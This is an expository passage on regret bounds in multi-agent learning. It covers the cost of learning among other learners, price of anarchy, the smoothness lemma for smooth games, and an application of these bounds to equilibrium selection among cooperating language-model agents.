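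Static regret in the same setting, by contrast, has a lower bound of order min{√(2^H·T), T}, so the factor of 2^(H/2) cannot be removed in general. For H = 20 the factor is about 1,000, so reaching the same average regret takes about a million times as many episodes as it would without the factor.

The table below lists the main settings, omitting constants, logarithms and, except where shown, the size of the game. A dash means the papers for that row prove no lower bound that confirms the multi-agent factor.

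| Setting | Learner alone | Among other learners | Where the cost sits | Is it unavoidable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed repeated game, all players use adaptive Optimistic Hedge, static regret | ln d | √N · ln d | Factor | – |
| Shared linear system, static regret | √T | N√T or N²√T | Factor | Open |
| One program chooses every agent's action | √(AT) | √(A^N·T) | Factor, exponential in N | Yes, for arbitrary team rewards |
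| Opponent's actions hidden, static regret | √T | min{√(2^H·T), T} | Factor, exponential in H | Yes |
| One restarting learner among Hedge learners, dynamic regret | √T | (N−1)^(1/3) T^(5/6) | Factor and exponent | – |
| Self-play in a Markov game, exact returns, Markov benchmark | √T | T^(3/4) | Exponent | – |
| The same, benchmark with memory | √T | T^((3H−2)/(3H+1)) | Exponent | Partly, for efficient algorithms |
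| Partner whose policy changes by 1/√T per episode, static regret | T^(1/4), if the partner cannot affect transitions | T^(11/14) | Exponent | No |
| Drifting game, known budget Δ, dynamic equilibrium regret | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4) | Exponent | Open |
| The same, unknown budget | Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Δ^(1/5)T^(4/5) | Exponent | Open |
| Partner whose policy changes by a constant amount | √T | No efficient sublinear algorithm | Barrier | Yes, if learning parities is hard |
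| All agents learn independently, benchmark with memory | √T | No efficient sublinear algorithm | Barrier | Yes, if PPAD ≠ P |

The exponent 11/14 is avoidable because playing the best reply to the partner's last policy gives √T.

### What low regret leaves open

Regret compares an agent with its own alternatives, so even zero regret does not show that the agents do well together. In the corridor's symmetric equilibrium, both robots have zero dynamic regret and together earn 1.6 per episode, but they would earn 2.8 by taking turns.

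The price of anarchy measures this loss as the best possible total reward divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For the corridor, it is 2.8/1.6 = 1.75. No equilibrium is worse than the symmetric one, because either robot can secure 0.8 by always waiting. For the same reason, two robots with vanishing static regret average at least 1.6 together in the long run. Some authors report the inverse, the worst equilibrium's share of the optimum, which is 57% here.

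Lower regret can even go with a lower total. In an example by Crippa and colleagues, two sellers charge either 1 or 2, and customers become more sensitive to price halfway through the season. The high price is each seller's better choice in the first half, whatever the other does, and the low price is in the second. From their demand formula, one can work out the income per potential customer:

| | First half | Second half | Average |
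|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller's income if both follow the change | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Each seller's income if both keep the high price | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Sellers who follow the change have zero dynamic regret. Those who keep the high price could each gain about 0.014 per round in the second half by undercutting the other, so their dynamic regret is linear, but they earn 20% more than the sellers who follow the change, at their customers' expense. In simulations by Crippa and colleagues, sellers using the bandit algorithm Exp3, which has low static regret, did not settle on the low price in the second half, while sellers using Exp3S, which allows for a change, did.

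### The smoothness lemma

Some games limit how much joint reward can be lost. Radanovic and colleagues prove this for their two agents with a shared reward, where agent 1 learns and agent 2 adapts in some unknown way. Let η(π₁, π₂) be the long-run average reward per step, and let η* be its highest value, reached by the pair (π₁*, π₂*). The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all policies π₁ and π₂,

η(π₁*, π₂) ≥ λη* − μη(π₁, π₂).

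If agent 1 plays its part of the best pair, a badly behaved partner can therefore do only limited damage.

The proof adds this inequality over all T episodes. Let R be agent 1's static regret and G the total of the average rewards η in the episodes played. Since π₁* is one of the fixed policies that regret compares with, G is at least what π₁* would have earned against the partner's actual policies, minus R. By smoothness, π₁* would have earned at least λTη* − μG. Hence G ≥ λTη* − μG − R, and solving for G gives

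G/T ≥ [λ/(1 + μ)]·η* − R/((1 + μ)T).

Because the first steps of an episode still depend on the starting state, a finite episode length H adds an error of at most 2(1 + λ/(1 + μ)) / (H(1 − e^(−1/ω))), where ω is the mixing time. For λ = 0.8, μ = 0, ω = 1 and H = 100, the error is at most 0.057.

The lemma uses only agent 1's static regret and doesn't assume that the partner learns well. If agent 1's regret is sublinear, the joint return tends to at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum as T and H grow. A multi-agent factor in R delays this but does not change this fraction, which depends only on λ and μ.

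The partner's influence on the transitions, I₂, helps to determine that limit. If rewards depend only on the state, the lemmas of Radanovic and colleagues allow μ = 0 and

λ = 1 − 2I₂ / ((1 − e^(−1/ω))η*).

With I₂ = 0.05, ω = 1 and η* = 0.8, agent 1 can secure 80% of the optimum. If ω is 10 instead, λ becomes negative and the guarantee is vacuous. I₂ would have to be at most 0.0076 to keep the 80% guarantee.

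### Smooth games with many players

The same argument works for N players with separate payoffs if we add up what each player would get by switching alone to its part of the best outcome. *Learning in Games* (2016) bounds the price of anarchy by 2.5 for congestion games in which each player's cost grows linearly with the number of users, and by 1.33 when each user is negligibly small. For auctions, the bound is 1.58 if the winner pays its own bid and 2 if everyone pays. These bounds hold for no-regret learners as well as at Nash equilibria. *Meta-Learning in Games* (2022) calls λ/(1 + μ) the robust price of anarchy because it applies to every coarse correlated equilibrium. It lists simultaneous second-price auctions as (1, 1)-smooth, so learners in these auctions reach at least half of the optimum.

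Adding up N players' regrets puts a factor of N into the bound. Crippa and colleagues show that if each player's regret is at most g(T), the total reward falls short of the guaranteed share of the best total by at most N·g(T)/(1 + μ). If the best total also grows in proportion to N, the bound on the relative shortfall does not depend on N. But if all the players compete for one corridor, the best total stays about the same as N grows, and with g(T) of order √T, ten times as many players need 100 times as many rounds to get the same relative bound.

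In a fixed game, players with low dynamic regret have the same worst-case total payoff as players with low static regret, because Crippa and colleagues prove that any coarse correlated equilibrium can still arise. The players can follow a schedule that repeats the equilibrium's mix of actions in short cycles, and switch to a robust learning rule if anyone departs from it. No player could gain much by deviating over any long stretch, so dynamic regret is low.

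The stronger benchmark does help when the game changes. Suppose one joint outcome is worth 1 per round in the first half and 0.4 in the second, and another is worth 0.4 and then 1. A planner who cannot switch outcomes gets 70% of the optimum, and one who can switch once gets all of it. If the games are (1, 1)-smooth, the guaranteed share is 35% for players with low static regret and 50% for players with low regret against a benchmark that switches once. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for games in which new players randomly replace old ones. In four classes of such games, learners that adapt to recent conditions keep total welfare high even with considerable turnover.

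Checking smoothness directly in a Markov game requires comparing the long-run values of all policies. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) instead derives smoothness from separate conditions on the rewards and the transitions. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) shows that when each agent's state evolves separately, checking the rewards and total welfare at each step is enough.

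Smoothness guarantees a share of the optimal total payoff, but finding the best equilibrium is harder. T rounds of learning produce a mixture of T joint strategies, and the players choose independently within each one. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proves a hardness result for two-player games with n actions each. For any constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a mixture of n^(1−δ) such strategies that is close to both a coarse correlated equilibrium and the best total payoff, if both errors must shrink polynomially with n. Efficient learners therefore need roughly n rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate fully. With n strategies the problem becomes easy, because a linear program finds the best equilibrium, which can be written as a mixture with one strategy for each of player 1's actions.

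### Language-model agents

*ALIGN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies regret bounds to a group of language models that solve problems together. Several models each submit an answer, another model ranks the answers, and the submitting models adjust their choices with exponential weights. Each agent's static regret is at most (1/4 + K)√T, where K is the divergence between the benchmark policy and the agent's starting policy. This bound contains no factor of N, the number of agents. N appears in the bound on the distance from equilibrium, which adds up all the agents' regrets and a sampling error proportional to N.

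With 16 candidate answers per agent and 95% confidence, bringing that distance below 0.1 takes about 98,000 rounds for three agents and 12 million for thirty. The experiments used three agents and at most 20 rounds. At 20 rounds the bound is about 7, but the largest possible gain from deviating is 2, so the theorem does not explain the measured improvements in accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues also state that the agents' separately averaged policies approach a Nash equilibrium, which low static regret does not guarantee in general. Suppose the corridor robots play a single step per round and alternate who goes. Neither has positive regret. But if their policies are averaged separately, each robot goes half the time, independently of the other. Each then earns 0.45 on average and could earn 0.5 by always going, so these policies are not a Nash equilibrium. Only the average of their joint play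 is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies which equilibrium a multi-agent system settles on. Language-model agents may, for instance, divide a problem into parts or debate a single solution. Each convention can be an equilibrium, but a system that mixes them performs badly. The paper defines regret as the total reward of a fixed reference equilibrium minus the agents' total reward, summed over T learning iterations.

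If the agents' joint policy approaches the reference equilibrium at a rate of 1/√t, the regret is of order N√T/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. The factor N comes from summing the rewards of N agents, so it does not appear in the average loss per agent. However, if only each agent's own policy is known to be within c/√t of its target, the joint policy may be N times as far away. Each agent's loss then also contains a factor of N, and ten agents need 25 times as many iterations as two to reach the same average loss per agent.

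If the system plays a worse equilibrium with probability at least p in every iteration, and that equilibrium's total is lower by D, the regret over T iterations is at least pDT, which is linear in T. In the corridor, robots that take turns in 90% of episodes and play the symmetric equilibrium in the rest lose an average of 0.12 per episode, or 1,200 over 10,000 episodes, while their dynamic equilibrium regret stays at zero.

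Xie and colleagues also derive linear regret for debates in which the agents keep randomising so that their opponents cannot exploit them. The result holds only if randomising lowers the total reward. In matching pennies, the players randomise forever, but their payoffs always add up to zero, so randomising does not reduce the total.

One remedy is to reward each agent for randomizing its choices, with a weight called the temperature. If the temperature is high enough relative to the agents' influence on one another, the game has only one equilibrium and learning converges to it quickly, so regret against it stays bounded however long the agents learn. But that equilibrium may not have the highest total reward, and the reward for randomness moves it away from the equilibria of the original game.

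The simplest sufficient condition is very demanding. With rewards between −1 and 1, three agents and γ = 0.9, it requires a temperature above 165, which makes an agent's best action at most 13% more likely than its worst. A second condition depends on how strongly the agents affect one another and can allow much lower temperatures, but Xie and colleagues treat it mainly as a design principle because it can be too strict for language models.
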